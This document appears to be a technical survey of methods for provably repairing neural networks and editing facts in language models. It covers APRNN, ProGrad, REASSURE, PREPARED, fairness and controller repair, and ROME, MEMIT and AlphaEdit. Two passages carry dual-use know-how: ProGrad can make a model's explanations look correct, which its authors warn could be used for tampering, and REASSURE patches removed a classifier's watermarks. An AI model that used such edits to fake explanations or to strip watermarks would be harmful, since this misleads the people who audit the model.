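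APRNN can also give a listed input a new activation pattern: the user names a reference input, and APRNN requires the listed input to take on its pattern. In an example from Tao and colleagues, a small network with one input x must output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs have the same activation pattern, so the network is linear between them. Its output at 3 is therefore the average of its outputs at 2.5 and 3.5, which can be at most 0.45 if those two outputs meet their limits. No edit to the value channel of a decoupled network can meet all three requirements, and APRNN also fails if it keeps the original pattern. With 1.5 as the reference input for 2.5, one unit has to be off at 2.5 and on at 3. This puts a bend in the network's function between the two inputs, and APRNN finds an edit that works.

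Solving the program for every pattern would find the best edit to these weights and biases, but n listed inputs and k units can produce up to 2ᵏⁿ patterns. A verifier for Goldberger and colleagues' query has to do the same kind of search, although it can rule out many patterns at once.

In the toy network, the choice of allowed edits determines whether any edit can satisfy the specification and, if so, how small that edit can be. The table gives the smallest L∞ parameter change that achieves y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1 on (3, 4).

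| Allowed changes | Smallest change |
|---|---|
| First-layer weights, any activation pattern | 0.721 |
| First-layer weights of the value channel in a decoupled network | 0.293 |
| First-layer weights, original pattern kept | no edit exists |
| First-layer weights and all biases, original pattern kept | 0.228 |
| All weights, any pattern | 0.718 |
| All weights and biases, any pattern | 0.222 |

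If the pattern stays the same and the biases stay at zero, y₁ − y₂ is −2 times the value of the second unit, so it is never positive. Changing the output biases can make it positive. The last two rows are the true minima over ordinary networks, with and without biases. They are slightly smaller than the single-layer results because they change the weights of both layers, which a linear program can't do. The difference is tiny here but could be larger in a deep network.

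### How APRNN's edits affect other images

Tao and colleagues edited three ReLU classifiers to correct their outputs on 100 foggy digits, with APRNN and with their own version of the decoupled method. They measured, in percentage points, the accuracy lost on 10,000 clean digits and gained on 9,000 other foggy digits.

| Layers × width | APRNN: lost, gained, time | Decoupled: lost, gained, time |
|---|---|---|
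| 3 × 100 | 1.3, 31.5, 5 s | 2.1, 23.3, 187 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.7, 19.1, 92 s | 9.6, 9.2, 11 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.4, 24.7, 372 s | 3.9, 6.6, 15 s |

APRNN lost less accuracy and gained more on all three networks. The two methods started from the same layer only in the 9 × 100 network, so the results for the other two partly reflect the choice of layer. Accuracy on the other foggy digits started below 20%, so even the best edit left nearly half of them wrong.

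A lookup table that stores the 100 images with their correct labels meets the same specification in under a second, with no loss of accuracy on clean digits and no gain on other foggy digits. Guaranteeing correct outputs for a finite list therefore takes little computation, and the reason to edit the weights instead is that the correction may carry over to other inputs. REASSURE, a method by Fu and Li that attaches a small patch network for each region it corrects, had the same effect on accuracy in this test. It took over four hours on the largest classifier, and each patch can have more parameters than the original network.

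APRNN also scales to much larger classifiers. Tao and colleagues used it on ResNet152 and VGG19, which have 60 and 144 million parameters, to correct 50 misclassified images at a time. The edits took between half an hour and an hour and lowered accuracy on 50,000 ordinary images by at most 1.33 points. The decoupled method ran out of memory. After APRNN corrected 50 foggy photographs, accuracy on the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog rose by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19. This is an easier test of generalization than the digits, since the edited network had already been corrected on the same scenes.

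The results were much worse for networks without ReLUs. Correcting 100 foggy digits lowered clean accuracy by 25 points in a small network with Hardswish units and by 42 points in one with GELU units, which most transformers use. Hardswish is linear only below −3 and above 3, so for every listed input the activation conditions push each unit's value out of the range between −3 and 3, even where the correction doesn't need it. This can require large changes to the weights, which makes the approach in its current form unpromising for language models.

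### Constraining gradients instead of outputs

A specification can also limit how strongly an output responds to each part of the input. The output's gradient with respect to the input measures this response, and many methods for explaining a network's decisions rely on it. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, look for the smallest parameter change that makes the gradient at each listed input satisfy given linear constraints.

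ProGrad reuses APRNN's activation conditions, which fix which ReLU units are on. The network's gradient is then a product of the layers' weight matrices, leaving out the units that are off. If only one matrix may change, the gradient is linear in the unknown weights, and a linear program can constrain it. Biases do not appear in the gradient, but they help to satisfy the activation conditions.

Here too, the linear program finds the smallest change only among those that keep one activation pattern. Suppose that y₁ − y₂ in the toy network must not change with x₁ at the input (3, 4). If the pattern stays the same, the weight from x₁ into the second unit has to fall from 2 to 0, so the L∞ distance is at least 2. Switching that unit off also satisfies the constraint, at a distance of only 2/7. Tao and Thakur define their problem as a minimum over all parameters, so the linear program's solution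 satisfies the constraint but may be far from that minimum.

The first large test of ProGrad used images that a ResNet misclassified only after noise was added. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based explanation method, produces a heat map of the parts of an image that raise the score of a class. The edit had to make the heat map of each noisy image match that of the clean original, to within 1% of the map's range for 100 images or 5% for 1,000 images. In ResNet152, 7% of the pixels met the limit before editing in the 100-image test, and 31% did in the 1,000-image test. Three fine-tuning methods hardly changed those shares, while ProGrad raised both to 100%. The 100-image edit took 22 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 78.3% to 78.1%, while the 1,000-image edit took almost four hours and lowered it to 77.4%. ResNet50 lost slightly more accuracy, falling from 76.1% to 75.4% with 100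 images and to 74.3% with 1,000.

The second test edited two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each had misclassified certain sentences as positive or negative, while a larger model of the same family had classified them correctly. Integrated gradients, another explanation method, scores each token by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the sentence. The edit had to bring these scores within set limits of the larger model's scores for 100 or 200 sentences. Between 25% and 38% of the scores met the limits before the edit, and all of them did after ProGrad ran for 9 to 32 minutes.

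| Model | Accuracy before | After editing on 100 sentences | After editing on 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.6% | 60.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.9% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning never met more than 67% of the limits, and in most runs it reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing between two labels. Tao and Thakur picked the fine-tuning settings that met the most limits, so other settings might have given higher accuracy. In one run on Qwen3, fine-tuning reached 89.2% accuracy, higher than ProGrad's.

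Llama's accuracy barely changed even though the edit made its explanations match those of a better model. A correct-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model judges sentences well, at least when someone has edited the model to produce it. Tao and Thakur warn that people could use ProGrad to tamper with explanations.

### Between the listed inputs

A proof for listed inputs covers only those inputs, and because a minimal edit only just satisfies the specification, inputs very close to a listed one can still fail. In the decoupled toy network, the edit gives (3, 4) label 1 with the required margin of 0.1, but the network still outputs label 2 at (3.03, 4). If moving the input by a distance r changes the difference between two scores by at most L·r, a margin of m guarantees the same label for every input closer than m/L, which is about 0.02 here. Larger networks can have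 a much larger L, so finding a useful radius requires computing an upper bound on L for the edited network.

Correct outputs at two inputs don't guarantee correct outputs between them. Tao and colleagues edit a one-input network so that its output lies between 0 and 0.4 at x = 1.5 and at x = 3. The edited network outputs 0.35 and 0.4 at those inputs, but 0.53 at x = 2. One of its units switches on at x = 2 and lowers the output beyond that point, so the output peaks between the two listed inputs.

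Listing more inputs helps, but the edited network can still fail on inputs that are not listed. In another test, Tao and colleagues took 24 five-dimensional boxes of sensor readings in which an aircraft network broke its safety rules. They sampled 1,368 points from the boxes and used the decoupled method to correct the network's output at every point. The edited network still broke the specification elsewhere in the boxes. Outside the boxes, the edit also corrected 92.6% of 169,625 inputs on which the original network had been unsafe, leaving more than 12,000 uncorrected.

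If the edited network is linear on a region and the list contains all the region's corners, then any linear limits that the outputs satisfy at the corners also hold throughout the region. This is because every output in the region is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners.

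## Provable edits for whole regions of inputs

APRNN, a method by Tao and colleagues, uses this property of corners to edit a network on whole regions. It makes the edited network linear on a region by giving every corner the same activation pattern. In one test, each region contained every blend of seven rotated copies of a foggy "8", so it had only seven corners even though the images had 784 dimensions. Most regions have far more corners. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, n is 3,072 and the number of corners has 925 digits.

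Without a short list of corners, a program can't write down all the constraints, and checking even one proposed edit takes a verifier.

In the toy network, suppose label 1 must score at least as high as label 2 for all x₁ between 2.9 and 3.1 and x₂ between 3.9 and 4.1. The earlier first-layer edit of size 2/7 corrects the centre of this box, (3, 4). But at the corner (3.1, 3.9), the second hidden unit still has the value 0.3, so label 2 scores higher. Switching the unit off throughout the box requires a change of 2.3/7 ≈ 0.33.

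### Counterexample loops

The counterexample loop described earlier replaces the region with a growing list of inputs. It alternates between finding the smallest edit for that list and using a verifier to search for another violation. In the toy network, a list containing only (3, 4) gives an edit of size 2/7. The verifier then returns the worst counterexample, (3.1, 3.9), and the next edit, of size 2.3/7, passes the verifier's check.

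Boetius and colleagues prove that if every round finds the smallest edit for its list and the loop ends, the result is the smallest edit for the region. Any edit that satisfies the specification on the region also corrects the listed inputs, so the smallest edit for the list can't be larger than the smallest edit for the region. An unfinished loop therefore still gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest edit for the region.

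Boetius and colleagues also study when the loop is certain to end. The first four rows of the table cover the case where the verifier always returns the worst counterexample.

| Setting | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, polytope of inputs | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, box of inputs | yes |
| Neural network, bounded set of inputs | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded set of inputs | no |
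| Verifier that may return any counterexample | no, even for a linear model |

For a linear model with a linear specification, the worst violation always lies at a corner of the input region. Each edit corrects every corner found so far, so each new counterexample is a new corner, and eventually no new corners are left. The same argument works for a single unit on a box, because its output only rises or only falls as one input increases. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move after each edit.

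The counterexample for unbounded inputs is a network with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Its outputs are ReLU(θ₁θ₂) and ReLU(θ₁x + θ₂), and they must add up to at least 1 for every real x. The objective is to minimize the first output at x = 0. The parameters (0, 1) satisfy the specification with an objective of zero. But the loop may start from (−1, 1), where the objective is also zero but the specification fails at x = 1. The parameters (−1, 2) correct that failure but fail at x = 2, (−1, 3) fail at x = 3, and the loop never ends. Minimizing the distance from the original parameters would keep the parameters from growing without bound in this way, since no edit would be larger than the minimal edit for the whole region.

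If each edit must bring the satisfaction function to at least a margin m > 0 on every listed input, and the parameters stay within a bounded range, then the loop always ends on a closed and bounded region, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns. If it never ended, some pairs of edits would be arbitrarily close together. In each pair, the earlier edit gives a negative value on the counterexample found for it, while the later edit gives at least m on the same input. The satisfaction function is continuous, so its values for two edits that are close enough can't differ by that much. The margin makes the final edit slightly larger, and this argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

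In practice, searching for the worst counterexample often takes more time than it saves. Boetius and colleagues repaired digit classifiers and aircraft networks with two versions of the same verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that searched for the worst. Searching for the worst usually took fewer rounds but more time overall. A falsifier, which searches for violations quickly but can't prove that none exist, was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped early and sometimes found worse violations. Running the falsifier first and calling the verifier only when the falsifier found nothing more made repairing the digit classifiers much faster.

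### A patch for each linear region

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, one for each activation pattern that occurs. REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small patch networks, each of which corrects one region and is built from two parts.

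The first part is a linear correction p(x) = cx + d. A linear program chooses c and d so that the corrected output is acceptable throughout the region A and the largest correction on A is as small as possible. It uses linear programming duality to avoid listing the corners. The second part, the support network g, equals 1 on A and falls to 0 a short distance outside it. With a constant K at least as large as any value of |p(x)|, the patch is

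h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K).

On A, g = 1 and h(x) = ReLU(p(x)) − ReLU(−p(x)) = p(x). Where g = 0, both terms are zero and the output doesn't change. Between these two regions, the patch gradually goes to zero, so the edited network stays continuous.

In Fu and Li's example, a network's output, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), must stay between 0 and 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The output exceeds 2 only in the region where both units are on. There it equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). The correction −(x₁ + x₂)/2 lowers this output from 3 to 2 at (1, 1) and from 2.6 to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9).

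They prove that if the support network falls off steeply enough, the patch leaves all regions that don't touch A unchanged and doesn't make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. The patch also minimises the largest change in output among ReLU networks that satisfy the specification and are linear on A. The narrow spike in an earlier section had no minimum because narrowing it reduced the average change, but the distance here is the largest change, which doesn't shrink as the patch gets narrower.

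Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs. The network was supposed to advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder was near and approaching from the left, but it violated this rule on 87 linear regions. REASSURE corrected all of them in 2.5 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the decoupled method of Sotoudeh and Thakur lowered it to 85.6%. Fu and Li also checked 79 regions where the network had correctly advised a strong left turn for intruders from the right. REASSURE introduced no errors in these regions, while the decoupled edits introduced errors in up to 8% of them, depending on how many faulty regions they corrected.

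The patches also removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier without lowering its 96.8% accuracy. Someone who knows the watermarks and can add units to the network can therefore remove them even if they resist small weight changes.

Such a local correction doesn't carry over to other inputs. In another test, REASSURE corrected 100 misclassified digits from the test set, and test accuracy rose from 98% to 99%. Those digits were 1% of the test set, so they account for the whole gain. Patches can instead start from a hidden layer, which makes them smaller and may help with inputs that have similar features. The changes are then local in the hidden features but not necessarily in the images. When Fu and Li did this for a large image classifier, correcting 50 images lowered its accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%.

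The number of parameters REASSURE adds grows with the number of faulty regions. Tao and colleagues calculate that each patch adds 164,851 parameters to a digit classifier that has 89,610. To guarantee correct behaviour on a whole box, REASSURE also needs a complete list of the faulty linear regions inside it. The number of these regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and REASSURE has no way to find them.

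### The dispute over soundness and completeness

Fu and Li describe REASSURE as sound (every network it returns satisfies the specification) and complete (it always finds a repair). Tao and colleagues dispute both claims. They report that if two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. It also fails when two input polytopes with different requirements overlap the same faulty region, because it adds both patches there. Where two faulty regions with different requirements meet, the support networks can produce outputs that violate both requirements.

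They argue that REASSURE is incomplete, using the previous section's example, in which three inputs lie in one linear region but no straight line can produce their required outputs. A valid repair exists, but REASSURE's single linear correction can't provide it.

Fu and Li's specification for regions has a single set of acceptable outputs, so objections based on different requirements for different regions don't apply to it. Their claim of completeness for individual inputs is too broad, because they allow each input its own correct output and the three-input example fits that definition.

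### Bounds with unknown weights

Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, replaces the specification with a finite set of stricter linear constraints and solves one linear program, so it needs neither the loop nor the list of linear regions. It computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value over the whole region, layer by layer, as many verifiers do. Unlike a verifier's bounds, which are computed for fixed weights, these must hold for whatever weights the linear program returns.

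Take a single product wx, where x can be anything from l to u and w is unknown. For any given w, the product is largest at one end of the interval, so its upper bound is max(lw, uw). The program represents this bound by a new variable V⁺ with the constraints

V⁺ ≥ lw and V⁺ ≥ uw.

Both constraints are linear because l and u are constants. Any V⁺ that satisfies them is a valid upper bound, and the smallest one is exact. The lower bound V⁻ must be at most lw and at most uw. Summing these bounds over all inputs and adding the bias gives the bounds z⁻ and z⁺ on a first-layer unit's pre-activation. These bounds are exact for a box because the inputs vary independently.

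Next comes the ReLU. It never decreases, so the unit's largest output is max(z⁺, 0), and the constraints

h⁺ ≥ z⁺ and h⁺ ≥ 0

again capture it exactly. The smallest output is max(z⁻, 0), but the condition h⁻ ≤ max(z⁻, 0) means "h⁻ ≤ z⁻ or h⁻ ≤ 0", and a linear program can't express "or". PREPARED uses h⁻ = c·z⁻ instead, with a constant c between 0 and 1. This is a valid lower bound because cz is never greater than max(z, 0). It is exact with c = 1 if the unit is on throughout the region, and with c = 0 if the unit is off somewhere in it.

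In the next layer, h⁻ and h⁺ replace l and u, but they are unknowns that depend on the first layer's weights. To avoid products of two unknowns, PREPARED freezes the later weights and lets only the later biases change. The sign of each frozen weight w is known, so the upper bound on the product of w and its input is w·h⁺ if w is positive and w·h⁻ if w is negative. The program requires the output bounds to satisfy the specification and minimizes the parameter change. Similar bounds exist for tanh, sigmoid and ELU units.

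### What a solution or a failure proves

Any solution to the linear program satisfies the specification throughout the region, because the true outputs lie between the bounds. The optimal solution is the smallest edit that these bounds can prove correct, but a smaller valid edit may exist.

The toy network shows how much the choice of c can matter. When only the first-layer weights can change and the distance is L∞, setting c = 0 for the first hidden unit lets the program find the true minimum for the box, 2.3/7 ≈ 0.33, by switching off the second unit. With any larger c, the first unit's lower bound is negative before the edit, and the edit must raise it to zero even though the unit's actual output is never negative. This takes a change of 5.3/7 ≈ 0.76, more than twice the minimum.

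If the specification also requires the margin y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.1, the program with c = 0 has no solution. With that choice of c, the first unit's lower bound is zero whatever its weights are, so the program can't prove that label 1 scores higher. With c = 1, it finds an edit of size 5.35/7 ≈ 0.76. A valid edit can therefore exist even when the linear program fails.

The bounds also get looser in later layers because they treat the units as independent. Two units may reach their largest values on different inputs, but the next layer's bounds are computed as if both could reach them on the same input.

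### How well PREPARED works

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and safety properties from a 2022 competition for verifiers. They found no efficient earlier method for this problem, so they built two baselines that kept editing a network until a verifier confirmed the property. One used DL2, which adds the property to the training loss, and the other used APRNN. Each method had ten minutes to make a network satisfy a single violated property, or an hour to make it satisfy all its properties together.

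| Task | PREPARED | DL2 with verifier | APRNN with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violated property (423 problems) | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties together (66 problems) | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds per single-property problem and was usually 10 to 100 times faster than the baselines. But the competition provides no test data, so Tao and Thakur couldn't measure the edited networks' accuracy, and an edit would have counted as a success even if it made the network useless for everything else.

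Their image experiments do measure accuracy. They edited a classifier with 17 million parameters for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and one with 52 million for the harder TinyImageNet. The edited network had to give the correct label throughout a box around each of 50 misclassified foggy images, within which each pixel value could change by up to 0.5/255 for CIFAR10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet. SABR and STAPS, which are training methods for robustness, ran until a verifier confirmed the result, while APRNN ran without a verifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the box.

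| Editor | CIFAR10: boxes corrected | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | TinyImageNet: boxes corrected | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 79.24% | 75.77% | 0 | 28.85% | 20.46% |
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.25% | 71.45% | 50 | 28.16% | 16.80% |
| DL2 with verifier | 50 | 73.59% | 70.42% | 47 | 22.83% | 15.06% |
| SABR with verifier | 50 | 57.10% | 52.72% | 50 | 20.24% | 13.38% |
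| STAPS with verifier | 50 | 57.38% | 54.26% | 50 | 20.84% | 13.14% |
| APRNN | 5 | 78.96% | 75.14% | 12 | 28.75% | 18.61% |

Among the methods that corrected every box, PREPARED preserved the most accuracy. Accuracy still fell by four percentage points on CIFAR10 when editing for 50 images, and certified accuracy fell by nearly as much on TinyImageNet. PREPARED also generalized less well than the three training methods. On 200 versions of the same TinyImageNet images with lighter or heavier fog, it classified 149 correctly, compared with 190 to 192 for the training methods. This difference matters more if the edit is meant to fix fog in general than if it is meant to fix only these images. PREPARED took 88 seconds on CIFAR10 and 11 minutes on TinyImageNet. SABR and STAPS were faster, but DL2 took 80 minutes on CIFAR10 and hit its four-hour limit on TinyImageNet.

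In another experiment, PREPARED edited a network that simulates the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle. The specification required the predicted flow to conserve mass and not to cross the edges of the simulated area, for every blend of the training inputs. The edit reduced the error in mass conservation on the test set from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same as in the reference data, but raised the overall prediction error from 0.26% to 0.50%.

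Tao and Thakur also edited BERT, an older language model, which classified sentences as positive or negative with 84.07% accuracy. The specification required the label to be correct under all small changes to the numbers that encode a sentence. For changes of up to 0.0001, a verifier certified 60 of 66 sentences before editing. PREPARED raised this to all 66 in 16 minutes and lowered accuracy to 83.52%. For changes of up to 0.0005, it raised the count from 24 of 26 to all 26, and accuracy fell to 82.42%. Neither DL2 nor APRNN got all the sentences certified in either test. The repairs were small, since only six sentences needed fixing in the first test and two in the second. The regions are also so small that they probably contain no other real sentence, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a paraphrase.

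Tao and Thakur acknowledge that PREPARED needs a formal property and that nobody may be able to write one for a chatbot's safety. They hope that simpler substitute properties, or properties learned from data, will help. An edit would then guarantee only that property, which may differ from what people mean by safety.

### Fairness among similar people

Some requirements relate a network's outputs to each other instead of fixing their values. Individual fairness requires the same decision for people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age. A broader version also covers people who differ slightly in other attributes. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) enforce this for every input in the neighbourhood of each person on a given list. Their method, ProF, requires the output to be either non-negative throughout a neighbourhood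 or negative throughout it.

ProF first uses gradient descent to change all layers except the last so that similar people produce similar features, using a small sample of training data to help preserve accuracy. A solver then finds the smallest L₁ change to the last layer that guarantees equal decisions. Each neighbourhood needs a yes-or-no variable to represent which of the two decisions it receives, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which is harder to solve than an ordinary linear program. Only the second step minimizes the size of the change, and it measures that change from the network produced by the first step, so the combined edit may not be the smallest change to the original network.

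To keep the second edit small, ProF uses bounds that preserve some of the dependence between units. In Ma and colleagues' example, a sensitive attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The two hidden units are ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂), and the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Each unit can reach 14, but they can't both do so on the same input. Treating them as independent therefore gives a lowest output of −1.8, while the true lowest is −0.6. With independent bounds, making all decisions positive requires changing the output weights by a total of about 0.129. With bounds that are linear in x₁ and x₂, the total is 0.098, and the smallest change that would work is 0.075.

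Ma and colleagues report that, in tests on four standard datasets, ProF reduced unfair decisions by an average of 95.93% across the full datasets and 93.16% across the whole input space. The best competing method achieved 71.44% and 72.67%. These averages are measurements, and the proof covers only the listed neighbourhoods. The constraint does not specify which decision is right. When a credit model treats two similar applicants differently, the solver may reject both if that takes a smaller change than accepting both.

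### Controllers whose mistakes come earlier

A controller's output affects its next input, so a violation can result from an action taken several steps earlier. For example, a car may be clear of an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop, and changing the controller's output at that point won't prevent a collision. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore edit controllers to satisfy a specification on all trajectories that start in a given region of states.

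ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one action in each. At each step, it computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for other actions that would keep the system safe, and moves back a step if there are none. A solver then combines the alternatives into one action per cell, preferring actions close to the original ones. The edit adds a correction in the selected cells and leaves the others unchanged, much like a REASSURE patch.

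Kresse and colleagues prove that this loop ends, since there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps. If the search tries every action and the solver doesn't run out of time, the loop also finds a safe controller whenever the reachability bounds can certify one. They don't guarantee the smallest edit, because the solver may reach a time limit and return a non-optimal solution.

In one test, a car followed a slower one. When ReachECO was given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, it certified all five trained controllers as safe for unlimited time. It took about two seconds per controller and changed about 8% of the actions. A loop that fine-tuned the same controllers on the verifier's counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%. When only collisions were specified as unsafe, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. A REASSURE patch for a different, already safer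 controller changed 1.2% of the actions, but its safety remained unproven because the verifier didn't support the patched network.

Another controller, which steered a car in two dimensions, had no unsafe episodes in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the reachability analysis couldn't certify it. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the analysis then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the edit may have corrected rare failures that the simulations missed, or may only have compensated for loose bounds. All three of their test systems have few dimensions, and they name larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

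## Closed-form edits in language models

Since the paraphrases of a question don't form a region, many methods for editing language models replace the specification with linear equations in one weight matrix. The smallest change that satisfies these equations has a formula, so computing it requires neither a verifier nor a linear program.

### A fact as a key and a value

A transformer processes text in layers and keeps one vector per token, called the hidden state. Each layer contains a small network, the MLP, which uses a matrix and a non-linear function to turn the hidden state into a longer vector k. A second matrix W then turns k into Wk, which the model adds to the hidden state. The editing methods in this section change only W, and most of them treat it as a memory that stores the value Wk under the key k.

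Suppose the model should complete "The iPad is produced by" with "Honda" instead of "Apple", an example from the CounterFact test set. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages that most closed-form editors share. In the first stage, the program searches for a target value by adding a vector to the model's internal state at the last token of the subject, "iPad", and adjusting that vector by gradient descent until "Honda" becomes likely. A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions about the subject, and random text in front of the sentence makes the result depend less on context.

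The program then changes W so that the key k at that token produces the target value v. The required change in the output is r = v − Wk. For several facts, the edit D must satisfy the earlier equation DK = R, where K holds the keys and R the required changes. *Moir* tests three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in which each key has between 11,008 and 14,336 entries.

### The smallest change to the matrix

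With fewer facts than key entries, many matrices D satisfy DK = R. We want the one with the smallest weighted norm tr(D C Dᵀ), the mean squared change in the layer's output on reference text. Introduce a matrix Λ of multipliers, one for each entry of R, and set the derivative of

tr(D C Dᵀ) − 2 tr(Λᵀ(DK − R))

with respect to D to zero. This gives DC = ΛKᵀ, so D = ΛKᵀC⁻¹. Substituting into DK = R gives Λ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹, and therefore

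D = R (KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹.

The formula requires C to be invertible and the keys to be linearly independent. To confirm that D is the minimum, write any other solution as D + E, where EK = 0. Its squared norm is

tr(D C Dᵀ) + 2 tr(D C Eᵀ) + tr(E C Eᵀ).

Since DC = ΛKᵀ, the middle term contains KᵀEᵀ = (EK)ᵀ, which is zero. The last term is positive unless E = 0, so every other solution is larger.

For one fact, the formula becomes D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ/ρ with ρ = kᵀC⁻¹k, and the squared norm is ‖r‖²/ρ. A key that points in directions that are rare in the reference text has a large ρ, so changing its value has little effect on other outputs.

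Take a layer with two inputs and one output. Let C = diag(4, 1), so the first input is usually twice as large as the second, and suppose the output for the key k = (1, 1) must change by 1. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and ρ = 1.25, so D = (0.2, 0.8). The expected disturbance is 4 · 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8. Minimizing the plain L₂ norm would split the change equally, giving D = (0.5, 0.5) and a disturbance of 1.25.

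C matters less as the number of facts grows. If there are as many independent keys as inputs, the only solution to DK = R is D = RK⁻¹, whatever C is. With more keys than inputs, the keys are linearly dependent and there is usually no exact solution. The largest batch in *Moir* has 20,000 facts for Qwen3-8B, whose keys have 12,288 entries, so a method for editing batches of that size can't require DK = R to hold exactly.

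### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME (Meng et al., 2022) applies the one-fact formula to a single layer. It uses a hard constraint, so the edited matrix produces the target value exactly.

MEMIT, from the same year, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimizes

‖R − DK‖² + λ tr(D C Dᵀ).

The solution is D = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹, which equals

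D = R (KᵀC⁻¹K + λI)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹.

This differs from the exact formula only by the term λI and approaches it as λ goes to zero. The extra term also keeps the solution defined when the keys are dependent. The experiments in *Moir* use λ = 15,000, chosen from five values between 500 and 30,000.

AlphaEdit (2025) makes protecting old inputs the hard constraint and correcting the fact the soft one. It computes a matrix P that projects onto the directions preserved keys don't use, so PK₀ = 0 for the preserved keys K₀. If there are no earlier edits to protect, the update is

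D = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

In practice, AlphaEdit treats directions below a threshold as unused. It penalizes every change in those directions equally, so it doesn't distinguish a direction that never occurs from one that occurs occasionally.

In the two-input example, the reference text uses both directions, so a strict projection would allow no edit. A threshold between 1 and 4 allows edits along the second input's direction.

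| Method | Edit D | Change achieved for (1, 1) | Expected disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint, plain norm | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Hard constraint, weighted norm (ROME) | (0.20, 0.80) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 (MEMIT) | (0.11, 0.44) | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Projection onto the second input (AlphaEdit) | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit disturb less here largely because they make only about half of the required change. An exact edit using only the second input would be (0, 1), with a disturbance of 1.

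### Curvature on the output side

The K-FAC norm, tr(G D C Dᵀ), also uses the matrix G to account for what later layers do with each output. *Moir* (July 2026) proves that under the hard constraint, minimizing this norm still gives the same edit as minimizing tr(D C Dᵀ).

Setting the derivative to zero now gives GDC = ΛKᵀ, so D = G⁻¹ΛKᵀC⁻¹. The constraint forces G⁻¹Λ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹, and substituting this back gives the earlier formula, which does not contain G. If G is singular, the formula still gives a minimum, but other edits may reach the same minimum.

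This result depends on R being fixed in advance. If a penalty replaced the constraint, G would stay in the equation for D. It is absent from MEMIT only because MEMIT's penalty omits it. G would also matter if we fixed only one combination of the outputs, uᵀDk, and the best edit would then change the output in the direction G⁻¹u. Output curvature can therefore help these editors choose the target value, before they apply the formula.

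### CrispEdit

CrispEdit (Ikram et al., February 2026) runs gradient descent on the edit loss, without a target value, and limits how much capability the model may lose. Output curvature therefore affects the result.

The program computes the two K-FAC matrices for each edited layer once, from Wikipedia text, and finds their eigenvectors. Pairing an input eigenvector with an output eigenvector gives a direction in which the weights can change, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature in that direction. At each step, the program removes the gradient's components in the high-curvature directions and updates the weights with the rest. The user sets the share of total curvature to exclude, which was 70% or 90% in the main tests. The program never checks whether the edit stays within the tolerance. It uses Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, so a step may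 include some movement in the excluded directions.

For a single layer and exact null spaces, CrispEdit allows every update direction that AlphaEdit allows. Ikram and colleagues used a small image classifier, whose exact curvature they could compute, to test whether the extra freedom helps. They trained it on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to recognize clothing while projecting the updates in different ways. At the same clothing accuracy, projecting with K-FAC preserved digit accuracy about as well as projecting with the exact matrices, which take much more computation. Projecting with the input matrix alone preserved less digit accuracy.

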